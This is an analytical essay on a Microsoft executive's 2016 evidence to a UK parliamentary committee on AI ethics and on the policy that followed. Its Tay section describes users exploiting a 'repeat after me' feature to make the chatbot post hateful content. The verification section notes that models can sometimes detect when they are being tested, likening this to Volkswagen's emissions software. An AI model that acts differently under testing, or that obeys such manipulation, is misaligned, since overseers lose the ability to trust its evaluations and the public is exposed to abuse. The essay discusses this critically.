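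Coplin illustrated the point with an example from a recent trip to Canada. He said that a British person's algorithm for making tea would warm the pot, pour boiling water on the tea bags and leave them to stew for a few minutes, while a North American's would produce a cup of lukewarm water with the tea bag and milk already in it. He called both "valid cups of tea" and said that the person drinking the tea would want to know who had written the algorithm.

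The tea example shows clearly how a program can carry its author's assumptions without the author noticing. But it describes a recipe that somebody writes down, whereas a machine learning system learns the recipe from data. A system trained on thousands of recordings of Canadian kitchens would make tea the Canadian way even if all its engineers came from Yorkshire, so the drinker would learn very little from knowing who wrote the program.

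The committee's main example of bias, in paragraph 47, was of this second kind. In 2015 Google's photo app, which labels pictures automatically, classified images of black people as gorillas. Crawford, Coplin's colleague at Microsoft, explained in *The New York Times* that such a system builds its model of the world from its training images, so one trained mostly on photographs of white people will be worse at recognising other people. This can happen even if the engineers are not prejudiced.

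People still choose the training data, and Ansgar Koene and Yohko Hatada of the University of Nottingham told the committee that those choices are likely to reflect "subconscious cultural biases". Their evidence gives some support to Coplin's remedies, diversity and "the right kind of internal regulation and processes". A more varied team might notice sooner that its training photographs are nearly all of white people. It would still have to test how well the app works for different groups, and Coplin did not mention testing.

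Coplin knew that a system can pick up bias after its makers have finished with it, because he had just told Dowd how users trained Tay to post abuse. Neither he nor the committee connected that episode with his account of bias. In paragraph 49 the committee contrasted him with the developers John Naughton of the Open University had described, who assume that algorithms are neutral. This was fair, since Coplin plainly did not think they were neutral. But the committee put his explanation two paragraphs after Crawford's without pointing out that he and Crawford attributed bias to different sources.

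Tea is also a low-stakes example, because a bad cup does little harm. Two questions later, Blackwood told Coplin that bias in AI weapons "might not have such a trivial outcome".

### Privacy

Coplin told Stringer that AI would work for society only with "some intelligent privacy", and that people had not yet worked out how to achieve it. He mentioned privacy again when Blackwood asked about leadership, but never explained what would make privacy "intelligent".

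Privacy here means people's control over who can obtain and use information about them. Cotton-Barratt had explained in May that AI gives people "less privacy from the same amount of shared data", because others can learn more from it. Someone who agrees to share a few facts may reveal others she never meant to disclose. Ordinary consent does not deal with this well, because she cannot easily agree to an inference she does not know anyone will make.

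The holiday-booking agent Coplin described would need a great deal of personal information. He told Dowd it would work because "we know who you are and we know the things you like to do". He did not say who "we" would be, how long they would keep the information, or whether the airlines and hotels the agent negotiated with would see any of it.

The committee found a more pressing case in the NHS. During the inquiry, the press reported that DeepMind was working with hospitals on an app to help clinicians detect acute kidney injury and on using machine learning to identify common eye diseases. Journalists asked how much patient data the company could see, whether patients had consented and who owned the data. The benefit and the loss of privacy come from the same records, so Coplin's call for both benefit and privacy does not settle how to balance them.

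In paragraph 51 the committee said that Coplin had raised "similar points" to Cotton-Barratt, which overstated the similarity. Cotton-Barratt had explained the problem and suggested keeping data in the right places under proper control, while Coplin had only said that somebody needed to work it out. The committee repeated its proposal from an earlier report for a Council of Data Ethics to weigh privacy against public benefit. The government had agreed and was setting up the council within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science.

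### Verification and validation

People need some way to test a system before they can hold its maker to account or find out whether it is biased. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what is needed in real use. A driverless car that brakes exactly as its designers specified but is still dangerous in London traffic would pass verification and fail validation.

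Systems that keep learning are harder to test because their behaviour may change after they pass. Innovate UK told the committee that "no clear paths exist" for checking autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time, and David Lane of Heriot-Watt University said that traditional methods of software verification could not be extended to them. Osborne was more hopeful, telling Mathias that the field was not where it should be, but "we can get there". Luckin wanted the public to learn enough about AI to do some of the checking themselves, but Mathias thought that was "expecting a lot of all the users".

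Coplin had two chances to say what Microsoft was doing. Green asked who should be responsible for verifying and validating the controls of driverless cars. He worried that manufacturers might put speed before safety, and mentioned Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had contained software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Coplin answered by discussing the ethical problems of search engines. Blackwood then asked him directly how far Microsoft had got (question 157), and he said he was not "that familiar" with the specifics.

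His answer was honest, and he did not work in engineering. But he had just told her that companies needed the right internal processes, and his answer gave the MPs no evidence that his own company had them. The committee left the exchange out of its report. The report's paragraphs on the subject (39 to 42) rely on academics and research bodies, and mention two pieces of work reported that June: DeepMind's research with Oxford on how people can safely interrupt an AI system, and a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two American universities on how AI systems might go wrong.

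Developers and government bodies now test models on simulated tasks and count how often they misbehave. Models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, which is a new form of Green's Volkswagen problem.

### Nadella's principles

Coplin's list was not his alone. On the day of the hearing, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay on AI in the online magazine Slate, according to Boyle (2016), in *Microsoft's CEO lays out his 10 Laws of AI*. ASU News' *In the news* (2016) gives its title as "The Partnership of the Future". Nadella set out six principles, which Coppock, in *Satya Nadella*, quotes in full. Four of them cover the same subjects as Coplin's answers:

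| Subject | Coplin to the committee | Nadella in Slate |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People must be able to inspect the pattern or rules behind a result | People should be aware of how the technology works and "what its rules are" |
| Accountability | The makers must answer for the outcome | Humans must be able to "undo unintended harm" |
| Bias | Algorithms contain their creators' biases | "Representative research" should keep "the wrong heuristics" from being used to discriminate |
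| Privacy | "Intelligent privacy", with no definition | "Intelligent privacy", meaning protections for personal and group information that "earn trust" |

Nadella's other two principles were that AI must assist humanity and that it must increase efficiency without destroying people's dignity. He also wrote that the future would not be about "human vs. machine", which is nearly how Coplin had opened his evidence.

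Nadella gave the definition of privacy that Coplin had left out, though he said little about what his "sophisticated protections" would be. His call for representative research addresses the problem of skewed training data more directly than the tea example does. Coplin was clearer on accountability. Nadella's proposal that humans be able to undo harm is useful, but it does not establish who must compensate an injured person, and some harm cannot be undone.

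Coplin's list has the same date as Nadella's essay and uses the same unusual phrase, "intelligent privacy", so it is very unlikely that he arrived at it independently. He was almost certainly giving Microsoft's public position, although he did not mention the essay or tell the MPs that these were company principles. MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella shares his thoughts on the future of artificial intelligence* (2016) reports that Nadella offered the principles for industry and society to "discuss and debate". The next day, at the Aspen Ideas Festival, he said that "the real thing we need are guidelines for the creators of AI", as Huddleston and Murray (2016) report in *CEO Daily*. The principles were therefore probably not yet binding on Microsoft's engineers, since Nadella would likely have said so if they were.

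In its later written evidence, Microsoft described something firmer, an ethical framework that it had been "developing and embedding" in its work on AI. The framework still covered transparency, accountability and privacy, but referred to fairness instead of bias. It also required AI systems to "perform reliably and safely", the subject on which Coplin had been unable to help Blackwood.

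## What government and industry should each do

According to the Science and Technology Committee transcript, Coplin told Stringer that four parties should work out the rules together: the tech industry, the government, non-governmental organisations such as privacy groups, and "the people who will ultimately consume the services". He said somebody had to find a way of "convening those four parties", but did not say who.

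He also did not say what should happen when the four disagreed. A privacy group and a company that depends on personal data will probably have different ideas of what "intelligent privacy" allows, and they cannot settle that dispute by conversation unless somebody has the authority to decide. He later gave the government part of that authority, telling Green it would have to "set a baseline of law". Above the baseline, he expected companies to rely on diversity and their own internal processes.

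### Stewardship and the safety net

When Blackwood asked what kind of leadership AI needed, Coplin answered "stewardship". He wanted the government to show people what the technology could do and to make building businesses with it as "friction-free as possible". He also wanted "a safety net from you to help us with" accountability, privacy and bias. He called this a delicate balance, but said it had to start with "something that is encouraging".

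The phrase "safety net" suggests remedies for harm more than checks before release, because a safety net catches people after they fall. Checks before release might prevent more harm, but they also create friction. Coplin did not name any rule he wanted the government to add or remove.

Wilson's evidence shows that rules can also make new technology easier to adopt. He told Stringer that a new generation of "collaborative" robots was arriving, but standards had not kept up, which left confusion about how firms could use them and what counted as safe. A manufacturer facing that confusion needs a clear rule before it can buy the robot. Innovate UK also told the committee that researchers and companies were asking for legal and ethical governance so that they could plan around it.

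Coplin was least clear about the baseline. When Blackwood asked whether any areas of AI should be off-limits, Coplin first said, "We should not be doing anything that is illegal." That was little help to legislators, who have to decide what the law should forbid. But he added that society had a duty to consider how people might use the technology to destroy life, and that "we need regulation to prevent that".

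Coplin's position on weapons went further than the government's. According to the Science and Technology Committee report, the government told a United Nations meeting in November 2015 that it was "not convinced of the value of creating additional guidelines or legislation" for autonomous weapons, because existing humanitarian law was enough. Moyes had proposed a specific rule that a human should choose the target. Coplin did not say whether he would support it.

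### The search engine's dilemma

Coplin's best argument for involving other people came from his time at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. As a user types, Bing compares the first few characters with billions of other queries and suggests the most likely ending. He said that a few years earlier, people had been asking Bing how to kill themselves painlessly. Answering was not illegal but was plainly "problematic", and Bing had to decide whether to do so. More recently, people had asked how to join ISIS. Coplin said he could not settle such questions "from a technology company perspective".

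The example shows why a legal baseline is not enough, since the law permitted both answering and refusing. It also shows that the decision cannot be based on statistics alone, because the most likely ending may be one the engine should not suggest.

However, Coplin treated completing the query and answering it as a single decision. Completing it may suggest the idea to someone who was going to ask about something else, while an answer goes to someone who has already asked. A company could reasonably stop completing the query and still have to think hard about answering it, and it could also show a helpline number in response.

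A search company also cannot wait for society to finish discussing what its search engine should show. The search engine has to return something within a second, even if that is a blank page, so the company makes the decision even if it does not feel entitled to. Parliament has since made part of that decision through the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires search services to minimise the risk of children encountering content that encourages suicide. The company still decides whether to show adults much of the content they may lawfully see.

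### Optimism first

When Green asked whether government alone should decide, Coplin repeated his list of four parties and said they had to start from "a naively optimistic view", all "unicorns and rainbows". He said everyone should understand that this view was naive, and "then and only then" work backwards to the risk of people using the technology badly. Otherwise he feared a downward spiral of distrust that would end with society turning the technology off.

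Coplin had a point about considering the benefits first. Nobody can judge whether a precaution is worthwhile without knowing what benefits it would give up. Someone who didn't know that AI might improve a diagnosis would see no drawback to banning it in hospitals. But this is a reason to start with an accurate view of the benefits. A deliberately naive view exaggerates them, so people who start from it will accept risks they should refuse.

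Coplin gave no example of a society turning off a useful technology out of distrust. Jennings came close to giving one at the May hearing, when he said that scientists had not engaged the public early enough about genetically modified plants. He proposed giving people the facts and "sensible views about what the future might be".

Winfield told the committee that people trust airlines because they know the industry is highly regulated, has an excellent safety record and investigates its accidents thoroughly. If he was right, managing risk in public can help win the confidence that Coplin wanted, so there is no reason to put it second.

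### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was a test of this advice. Coplin told Dowd that Microsoft wanted to find out whether it could build a program that conversed with people, and to see what a society would do with one. He stressed that Tay was research, not a commercial product. Fortune (2016) also described it that way when it appeared, and reported that it was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it.

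Users found that they could tell Tay to repeat their own words, and some of the results were "shockingly hateful", according to Neowin. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay then began to produce offensive messages of its own. Dowd asked whether the "repeat after me" function was built in or learned. Coplin called it "a blend of both things" and compared the users to a teenager teaching a younger brother to say the wrong words at the dinner table. The comparison fits Tay's own messages better than the ones it repeated, because a program can repeat a sentence on command without learning anything. It is also easy to predict that some users will ask such a program to repeat offensive things.

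Coplin admitted that Microsoft had been "a bit too naive" about its chatbot Tay and should have foreseen that people "would want to be naughty with it". He said he would do exactly the same again, but add filters to stop Tay from saying certain things, so that it might still look foolish but would not be hurtful.

He also blamed the users, saying he was "slightly depressed by humanity" because people's first thought was to "game the system". Dowd asked how a company that employed some of the smartest people in the world had failed to see it coming. Coplin replied that computer scientists become "naively wrapped up" in the potential of what they have made, and do not for a minute imagine that anyone would want to pervert it. When Dowd questioned this, Coplin said that good computer scientists do not.

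This was his weakest answer of the afternoon. People who design secure software spend much of their time imagining how others will abuse it. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his later advice to Green, because by his own account Tay's makers had missed the risk through naive optimism. He added that a research project "would not go through the same rigour as a product". But Microsoft had released Tay to the public on Twitter, and its status as an experiment did not make its insults less harmful.

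Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, had described the preparations differently in a company blog post, "Learning from Tay's introduction", on 25 March 2016. He wrote that the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with varied groups of users, and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. The team had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had missed the one that a coordinated group of users exploited. He did not explain what kind of abuse this was, but he took full responsibility for failing to foresee it.

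Coplin's answers imply that Tay had no filters, in which case the remedy is to add some. But if it had filters that failed, as in Lee's account, Microsoft needed people whose job was to keep attacking the system until they found what its designers had missed. Lee's account of what the team did is probably the better one, because he was writing on behalf of the organisation that built Tay.

Lee had called the missed attack a "critical oversight", meaning a mistake. When Dowd quoted the phrase, Coplin agreed but seemed to take "oversight" to mean supervision, and talked about technologists needing to "take a step back".

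Coplin told Dowd that Microsoft intended to bring Tay back, but did not mention that it had already done so once by accident. On 30 March, five days after Lee's apology, Microsoft released the bot again while testing it, and it tweeted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft had just promised to bring Tay back only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Microsoft cannot blame the second release on malicious users, and that release raises more doubt than the first about the internal processes Coplin recommended.

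### Xiaoice in China

To support his view that users were the problem, Coplin compared Tay with Xiaoice, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China. He said Xiaoice had had "over 40 million conversations" with Chinese teenagers, and that nobody had ever bullied it into doing things Microsoft did not want. According to Lee's post, 40 million people used Xiaoice. Coplin probably gave the number of users as the number of conversations, which would make his figure far too low.

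The comparison does not show that Chinese teenagers were better behaved, because filters and censorship could explain much of the difference that Coplin attributed to society. Lui reported in *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (November 2016) that Microsoft would not say whether the chatbot's filters covered politics. Chinese users were also writing on a censored internet, where posting abuse or forbidden opinions may have had consequences that it did not have on American Twitter.

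In August 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent removed Xiaoice from a chat app, along with another firm's bot, BabyQ. Xiaoice, also called XiaoBing, had said that its "China dream is to go to America", according to Fortune (2017). BabyQ had answered no when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Tencent said that independent companies supplied the bots and that the services would resume "after improvements", according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Tencent Takes Down Chatbot After it Criticizes the Ruling Party*.

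This happened more than a year after the hearing, so it does not make Coplin's statement false when he made it. A remark about moving to America is hardly comparable to Tay's abuse. But the episode complicates his hope that governments would help companies decide what their machines may say, because a government can use that influence to protect itself from criticism.

### What the committee recommended

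The committee did not mention Tay in its report, although the chatbot would have been an obvious example for paragraph 39. There the committee calls for ways to ensure that AI does not behave unpredictably "either by accident or maliciously", and Tay had behaved unpredictably in public only three months before the hearing.

The committee heard advice both for overseeing AI and against regulating it too early. TechUK said that frameworks for discussing legal and ethical questions were "vital", but warned that too much regulation at this stage could stifle innovation. Nelson expected that AI would probably need something like the Civil Aviation Authority, while Buckingham did not want "too much red tape around this at the wrong time". In paragraph 71 the committee decided that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but that careful scrutiny should begin at once, and Coplin could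 have accepted both conclusions.

The committee also noticed that several groups were writing principles separately. DeepMind had an ethics board, an international engineers' institute had started an initiative on autonomous systems, and a committee of the European Parliament was examining the law on robots. The MPs could not tell whether these groups were learning from each other. Geoff Mulgan, chief executive of Nesta, had written that it was "currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done".

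In paragraphs 73 and 74, the committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, to establish principles for developing and using AI and to advise the government on any regulation needed to limit it. The committee traced the idea to research institutes and to Nesta. The institutes, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had proposed a commission like Baroness Warnock's, which examined the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. Nesta wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission" with powers similar to those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution.

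Coplin had asked for a conversation but had not suggested an institution to hold it. In paragraph 66, on who should take part, the committee quoted his list of four parties and said that Cotton-Barratt had "similarly" recommended a broad community. But Cotton-Barratt listed AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and ministries, and left out campaign groups and ordinary users. The committee's own list began with academic and professional experts and added industry, NGOs and the public. It included all of Coplin's parties except the government, which the Commission was supposed to advise.

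Involving the public was difficult in practice. In March 2016 Sciencewise, the national centre for public dialogue on science policy, held a workshop called "RAS Policy and the Public" (robotics and autonomous systems), but it invited policymakers, academics and industry leaders. The committee did hear from Pupils 2 Parliament, a group of 61 children aged nine and ten, whose first priority for future robots was to help disabled people "move and walk".

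By the time the report came out, Microsoft had joined Google, Facebook, Amazon and IBM in a "Partnership on AI" to deal with ethical issues. Mathias welcomed the industry's interest but said it "does not absolve the Government of its responsibilities", according to HuffPost UK's *Government Accused Of Failing To Prepare For Artificial Intelligence Revolution*.

### What became of the Commission

Sir Alan Wilson, the Turing Institute's chief executive, wrote to the committee on 21 October 2016 that the institute would welcome the chance to lead the Commission's creation if the recommendation went ahead. Stephen Metcalfe, the committee's new chair, was pleased that the institute was ready. Tech Monitor, which quotes both men, called this a big step towards a national ethics board, but the government had not yet agreed to anything.

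The government did not take up the proposal when it replied in January 2017. According to a 2018 report on algorithms by the next Science and Technology Committee, published by UK Parliament, the government said that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the subject. The two academies had started a review, which the Royal Society (2016) described on the day the MPs' report came out as a study of data science and technologies such as machine learning. The review's co-chairs, Genevra Richardson and Ottoline Leyser, welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" (British Academy, 2017).

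The academies reported in June 2017. In 2018, MPs thought the report had set out important principles on data protection but had not addressed algorithms more generally. A temporary review could not replace a standing commission in any case, because the 2016 committee had wanted a body that would keep monitoring the technology as it changed.

In November 2017 the government announced an "industry-led" AI Council, an Office for AI to support it, and a £9 million Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Centre was the closest to what the committee had asked for, since it would review how the country governed data and AI and advise ministers on any gaps. An independent review published by the government recommended a larger research role for the Turing Institute, which had offered to lead on ethics, by making it the national institute for AI.

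The government promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing "in due course". The MPs of 2018 welcomed this and wanted the law to require an annual report to Parliament. They pointed out that their predecessors had first called for an oversight body more than two years before, in the report on big data. The government never put the Centre on a statutory footing, and in 2024 renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

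In 2016 the committee called sector-wide rules premature for a "nascent field", and by February 2026 Parliament had still not passed a general AI law. The UK relied instead on human rights and data protection law, on existing regulators in each sector, and on legislation for particular problems, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and driverless cars. It also had the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

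### Microsoft returns to Parliament

Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme, called the UK's approach "sensible" in evidence to MPs and peers on 25 February 2026 (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Like Coplin, she said that companies could not do this alone and asked for rules that left room for innovation.

But Badanes said that regulators should start with the products most likely to cause harm, and that strong regulatory frameworks would increase the public trust on which adoption depends. Her position is much closer to Winfield's argument about airlines than to Coplin's remarks about unicorns. Microsoft has an interest in both positions, since each would lead to more people using its products, but Badanes's gives legislators a starting point.

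She also answered the question Coplin had left open about call centres. She said people had a right to know when they might mistake an AI for a human, and when AI had materially shaped a decision about their rights, such as one about a job. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked how easily someone could conceal AI's involvement. She acknowledged that people can manipulate watermarks, the hidden or visible marks that identify AI-generated material, and recommended using several methods together so that one would survive if another failed.

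Coplin held "the people making the algorithm" accountable. Badanes divided responsibility among developers, the businesses that deploy their systems, and the platforms that carry the results, according to how much control each has. Her approach is more realistic now that one company's model may run inside thousands of other companies' products, but it also lets each party blame the others. She also held users partly responsible, especially those who try to manipulate information, which recalls Coplin's complaint about the people who corrupted Tay.

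The biggest change was that Badanes could describe Microsoft's own processes in detail, which Coplin had been unable to do for Blackwood. An independent assessment had identified five main human rights risks from the company's AI: bias and false output, misuse and unsafe deployment, working conditions in the supply chain, environmental damage, and unequal access. Badanes described extra review for sensitive uses, monitoring after release and a system for responding to incidents, and said that responsibility "does not stop at launch". However, Microsoft imposes on itself the requirements she called binding, and without outside inspection Parliament has only the company's word that it keeps to them.
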